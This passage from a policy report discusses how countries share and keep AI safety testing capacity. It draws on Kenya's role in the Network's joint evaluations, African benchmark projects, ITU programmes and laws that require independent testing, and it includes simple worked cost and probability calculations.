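No project that controlled only its design got beyond partial independence. This result is weakened by the study's definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without its own resources could hardly score high. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

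The line between constrained independence and dependent innovation is also uncertain. Under the coding rules, free credits from a technology company count as partial control of the resources. Adan and colleagues applied this rule to Lelapa AI, a South African company that used Microsoft credits, but classed three Masakhane projects that also relied on credits as externally controlled. Moving those three would give constrained independence six projects and leave dependent innovation with only the two reviews, but it would not change the ratings of independence. There may be good reasons for the different treatment. Masakhane's Uhura project, for example, tested models that stayed on the companies' servers.

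### Kenya and the other members of the Network

To find out whether the pattern was peculiar to poorer countries, Adan and colleagues also coded what each of the Network's ten members did in the three joint testing exercises. This gave 29 records, because the United States did not take part in July 2025. Seven of them are blank, since the report on the 2024 pilot names only the three institutes that led it. The other 22 divide as follows:

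| | Ran models | No record of running models |
|---|---|---|
| Led the exercise or designed part of it | 12 | 2 |
| No design role recorded | 1 | 7 |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models. Only France, in February 2025, and Kenya, in July 2025, worked on the design of an exercise without running models. France had run its own tests by the next exercise.

In February 2025, Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. By July they were designing tasks, and they built ten new ones with simulated tools, covering fraud, phishing and impersonation. France was the only other non-leading member to contribute new tasks.

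Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions, so Kenyan staff had little control over the scoring. They were best placed to spot the AI judges' mistakes, and Kiswahili was among the languages in which the judges were least reliable. Both reports list Kenyan staff as authors, but no public document gives Kenya the right to rerun the tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no public record shows that it has dedicated computing power.

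Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise lead testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and get direct access to models and computing power. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build.

A study of documents can't show whether Kenya wanted to run the models. There is no record of Canada, a much richer country, running any either, and it may have preferred to concentrate on languages. The study defines a collaboration as extractive for any participant with neither kind of authority. That would include the United States in February 2025, though it clearly had the means to run tests, and Japan in July 2025. The word "extractive" therefore suggests more about motives than the records support.

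The records are incomplete as well. They list Canada's work on Cantonese and Farsi, while Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) also lists Telugu. Contracts with companies are mostly secret, and a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Adan and colleagues plan interviews to find out how the institutes divided the work.

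### The case for specialising

Kenya's staff can judge answers in Kiswahili far more cheaply than Singapore's can, and Singapore already has a platform for running models. If Singapore runs the models and Kenya judges the Kiswahili answers, the two get more testing for the same money.

Suppose that ten institutes each want a hacking range, which costs $2 million to build and $100,000 to adapt to another institute's computers. If each built its own, they would spend $20 million. If one built it and the other nine adapted it, they would spend

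$$2 + 9 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

million dollars. Experienced staff are scarce too, and ten small teams competing for the same few experts might all end up too weak to do the work well.

Anton Leicht thinks that countries without leading AI developers can achieve more by governing how people use AI than by trying to constrain the developers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). On that view, a Kenyan regulator should test the chatbots that Kenyan banks use and leave most tests of unreleased models to others. ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) likewise argues that no country can build the entire AI value chain alone.

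A country may not need a dedicated institute to test AI. Australia ran models in both of the 2025 exercises but did not plan to open its AI safety institute until the first half of 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia and Canada agree to strengthen cooperation on AI safety*.

Specialisation becomes risky when a partner stops helping. Let *K* be the yearly cost of a small testing team, *L* the loss if the country has no test results when it needs them, and *q* the chance in any year that its partners won't supply them. If the team could fill the gap, it is worth keeping when

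$$qL > K$$

If a local testing team costs $500,000 and could prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth funding when the chance of that loss is above 5%. AISI briefly lost access to American models in 2026, which makes such a chance believable. A local team would not have solved that problem, because it can't test a closed model without access to it. It would be more useful for testing open-weight models and products already on sale in the country.

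### What to pool and what to keep local

The best division depends on the task:

| Task | Sensible arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing test software and report formats | Pool widely | One repair helps every user |
| Building hacking ranges and weapons-related tests | Pool among trusted institutes | They are expensive, and leaks are dangerous |
| Running large models | Pool, with a written right to use the computers | Few institutes can afford their own |
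| Choosing which harms to test for | Keep local | Common frauds and the law differ between countries |
| Adapting questions and checking AI judges | Keep local | Native speakers notice errors that outsiders miss |
| Publishing results and deciding what risk is acceptable | Keep local | The government answers to its own public |

Some of the local work is cheap. Suppose that an institute wants to know how often an AI judge is wrong in Kiswahili, and that the true rate is about 30%. With 200 randomly chosen answers, the 95% margin of error is

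$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{200}} \approx 0.064$$

or about 6 points. Two people who each spend two minutes on an answer would need about 13 hours in total. The institute could do this without running the model at all, provided the partner that ran it handed over the answers and had to correct the scores.

The right to publish may matter more than owning computers. If Kenya disagreed with Singapore's scoring, a separate Kenyan report would let readers compare the two judgements. A contributor that can publish only in the joint report has to persuade the other authors to include its disagreement.

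Pooling also requires people elsewhere to trust the result. ITU describes an initiative by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to link academic, corporate and national laboratories under a common protocol, so that a test run in Nairobi would count equally in New York. At a United Nations dialogue in July 2026, a co-chair called for steps towards mutual recognition of testing, and for every country to have the capacity to help define the rules. Without that capacity, mutual recognition could disadvantage newcomers, who would have to accept foreign results while producing few that others accept.

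### What remains when the project ends

On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and are "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The announcement gives no budget or timetable for either.

**Staff exchanges** can pass on skills that people rarely write down, such as how to recognise a broken tool from a transcript. After the exchange ends, those skills remain only as long as the employee does. If a trained employee has a 20% chance of leaving each year, the chance that they are still there after three years is

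$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

If the institute trained four people and each independently had a 50% chance of leaving, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one stayed. Sending several people for training, or having one return to teach the others, is therefore much safer than relying on a single expert.

Coordinated tests can give Canada code, logs and a procedure for repeating the tests, if the agreement lets it keep them. A published test in which Canada ran the models itself would be good evidence that the partnership had transferred capacity. Other countries will benefit less from the partnership's most sensitive exchanges, which are to go through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the Network's ten members, including Kenya, are outside the alliance.

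Public funding lasts longer when it pays for permanent staff. Canada's institute started in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency* reports a C$50 million investment to expand the institute under the national AI strategy of June 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) says the expansion is meant to help it conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models".

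Until then, the institute had worked mainly through other organisations. It funded university researchers through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, including ten projects announced in June 2025, and had started 13 government projects with the National Research Council. Although the government keeps the findings when a university grant ends, the people who know how to repeat the work stay at the university. Schwab and colleagues report that the research council had recently advertised for a team to evaluate the most capable models. If it hires permanent staff and gives them computing power, Canada will still have a testing team after the projects end.

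**Shared computing power** often disappears soonest. Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes behind the African projects and found none with long-term access that renewed automatically. Amazon's research credits, for instance, run in 12-month cycles. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, drew on five short-term sources of support. If a follow-up needed all five again and each had an independent 80% chance of renewal, the chance of getting them all would be

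$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

When the credits run out, a team still has its benchmark but may be unable to run it on the next model. Publishing a version that costs less to run can reduce this problem, and AfroBench, a test of 64 languages, has one. Funders could reserve computing time for several years, and developers could offer renewable access to their models. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, so evaluators should also get those rules in writing.

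**Training** has the same weakness as staff exchanges, and it also has to teach the right subject. In July 2026 the ITU announced its AI for Good Lab for developing countries. The *AI for Good Lab Concept Note* (2026) sets out a ten-month cycle that includes 12 hours of training based on the ITU's report on AI readiness, and separate practical training in an AI sandbox (a shared environment for experiments). The ITU helps provide computing credits. The country pays for events, equipment, and the ITU's staff time and travel, and can keep the equipment and any datasets. In the tenth month, the country and the ITU discuss whether to continue.

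The Lab is mainly for developing and piloting applications in fields such as health and farming. It also covers validation, which could help a ministry check a crop-advice chatbot, but twelve hours spent on readiness would not prepare the ministry's staff to test whether a model can hack a bank.

**Regional networks** can outlast the grants that pay for their projects. Masakhane has been involved in three of the twelve African evaluations, with different sources of computing power each time. Its contacts and language skills can carry over from one evaluation to the next. A network also lets small countries share a test that none could maintain alone.

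Members of a joint testing project still need control over what they share. RCC, a regional communications organisation, is developing a Central Asian sandbox for AI benchmarking with two Russian universities (RCC, *Benchmarks and AI Testing*, 2026). The sandbox will build capacity in Central Asia if institutions there can choose the tests and keep using the computers. If the universities keep control of both, Central Asian participants could end up in much the same position as Kenya.

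**The light first test** that France's INESIA recommends to institutes with few resources leaves a record of the question, the prompts and the reason for going further or stopping, which even a very small team can maintain. Such a test is good at finding common failures. If a chatbot fails on 10% of a certain kind of question, the chance that 30 random questions reveal at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

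If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing a failure is only 26%. If the test finds no failures, the institute can therefore drop a concern about frequent mistakes, but it would need a larger test or a partner to address one about rare and very harmful behaviour.

### Few laws require an outside test

A permanent team also needs steady work, and a law that required independent tests would create it. Schwab and colleagues looked for such laws in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer but influence how people use AI. They analysed laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills published by 30 July 2026, and found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification in sixteen of the jurisdictions. The categories below overlap:

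| Kind of provision | Number of 136 |
|---|---|
| Records self-assessment | 90 |
| Allows or requires an independent third party | 30 |
| Gives the task to a national authority | 30 |
| Sets up testing bodies or tools without requiring a test | 23 |
| Is part of binding law | 6 |

Two-thirds of the provisions involve self-assessment, so an organisation can often comply by checking its own system. Only two binding provisions require the company that built a model to evaluate it, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. (Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about South Korea, because their abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty.) The EU provision does not require third-party evaluation, but the Code of Practice often does for companies that sign it.

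Most provisions that mention safety testing don't specify what counts as passing, so an outside evaluator could test a product and still be unable to say whether it met the requirement. Eleven jurisdictions have a public testing body, but only the EU has given its body the power to act on its findings.

These figures count provisions rather than tests. New South Wales alone produced 13 of Australia's 25. A single strict law could create more work than dozens of guidelines, and companies can also hire outside testers when no law requires it.

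Governments can create demand for testing through their own purchases and through existing regulators. Japan's procurement guideline requires suppliers of generative AI to the government to verify a system before release and again after a major model update, which creates recurring work. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year.

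Draft bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. If Kenya's bill passes and enough companies need audits, local firms could afford to keep trained staff between international projects. If the regulator accredits mostly foreign firms, most of the money and experience will go abroad.

### What the ITU has done since 2025

The ITU has followed up on its 2025 workshop, though more slowly on testing itself than on related subjects:

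| Proposal from the 2025 workshop | What followed by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continue the dialogue on testing | A workshop on AI benchmarking and AI-powered testing on 10 July 2026 |
| Write technical reports on testing | Work began on a framework for AI testing |
| Hold early discussions on standards, possibly in a focus group | A new focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents |
| Build capacity to test | The AI for Good Lab, mainly for developing applications |

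ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026) describes the testing framework as one of several new work items from a meeting in Geneva that month. The study group also agreed four technical reports at the meeting, all on other subjects, such as counterfeit phones. The ITU has also published a standard for assessing foundation models, the general models on which developers build other products. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* explains that the standard covers qualities such as accuracy, reliability and security, and calls for reproducible methods. CADE's *ITU launches focus group on trust and identity for autonomous AI agents* (2026) describes the new focus group, which deals with how people and agents can identify one another and so doesn't replace a group on testing.

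The 2026 workshop, like the one in 2025, covered gaps in evaluation methods. The document detailing its outcomes could be useful to a new institute, but ITU (2026) lists it as restricted to users with an ITU member account. Publishing it would be an easy way to share more information.

The ITU has one advantage over the Network in spreading capacity, which is that its sandbox projects have reached countries outside the Network. Its *AI ambition to action* lists ten: Cameroon, India, Mozambique, Nepal, Peru, Tanzania, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The sandboxes already offer computing power, datasets and open models, so the ITU could add free test software such as Inspect and pay an experienced evaluator to teach it. Staff in Nepal could then write their own questions in Nepali, run them on an open-weight model and publish what they found.
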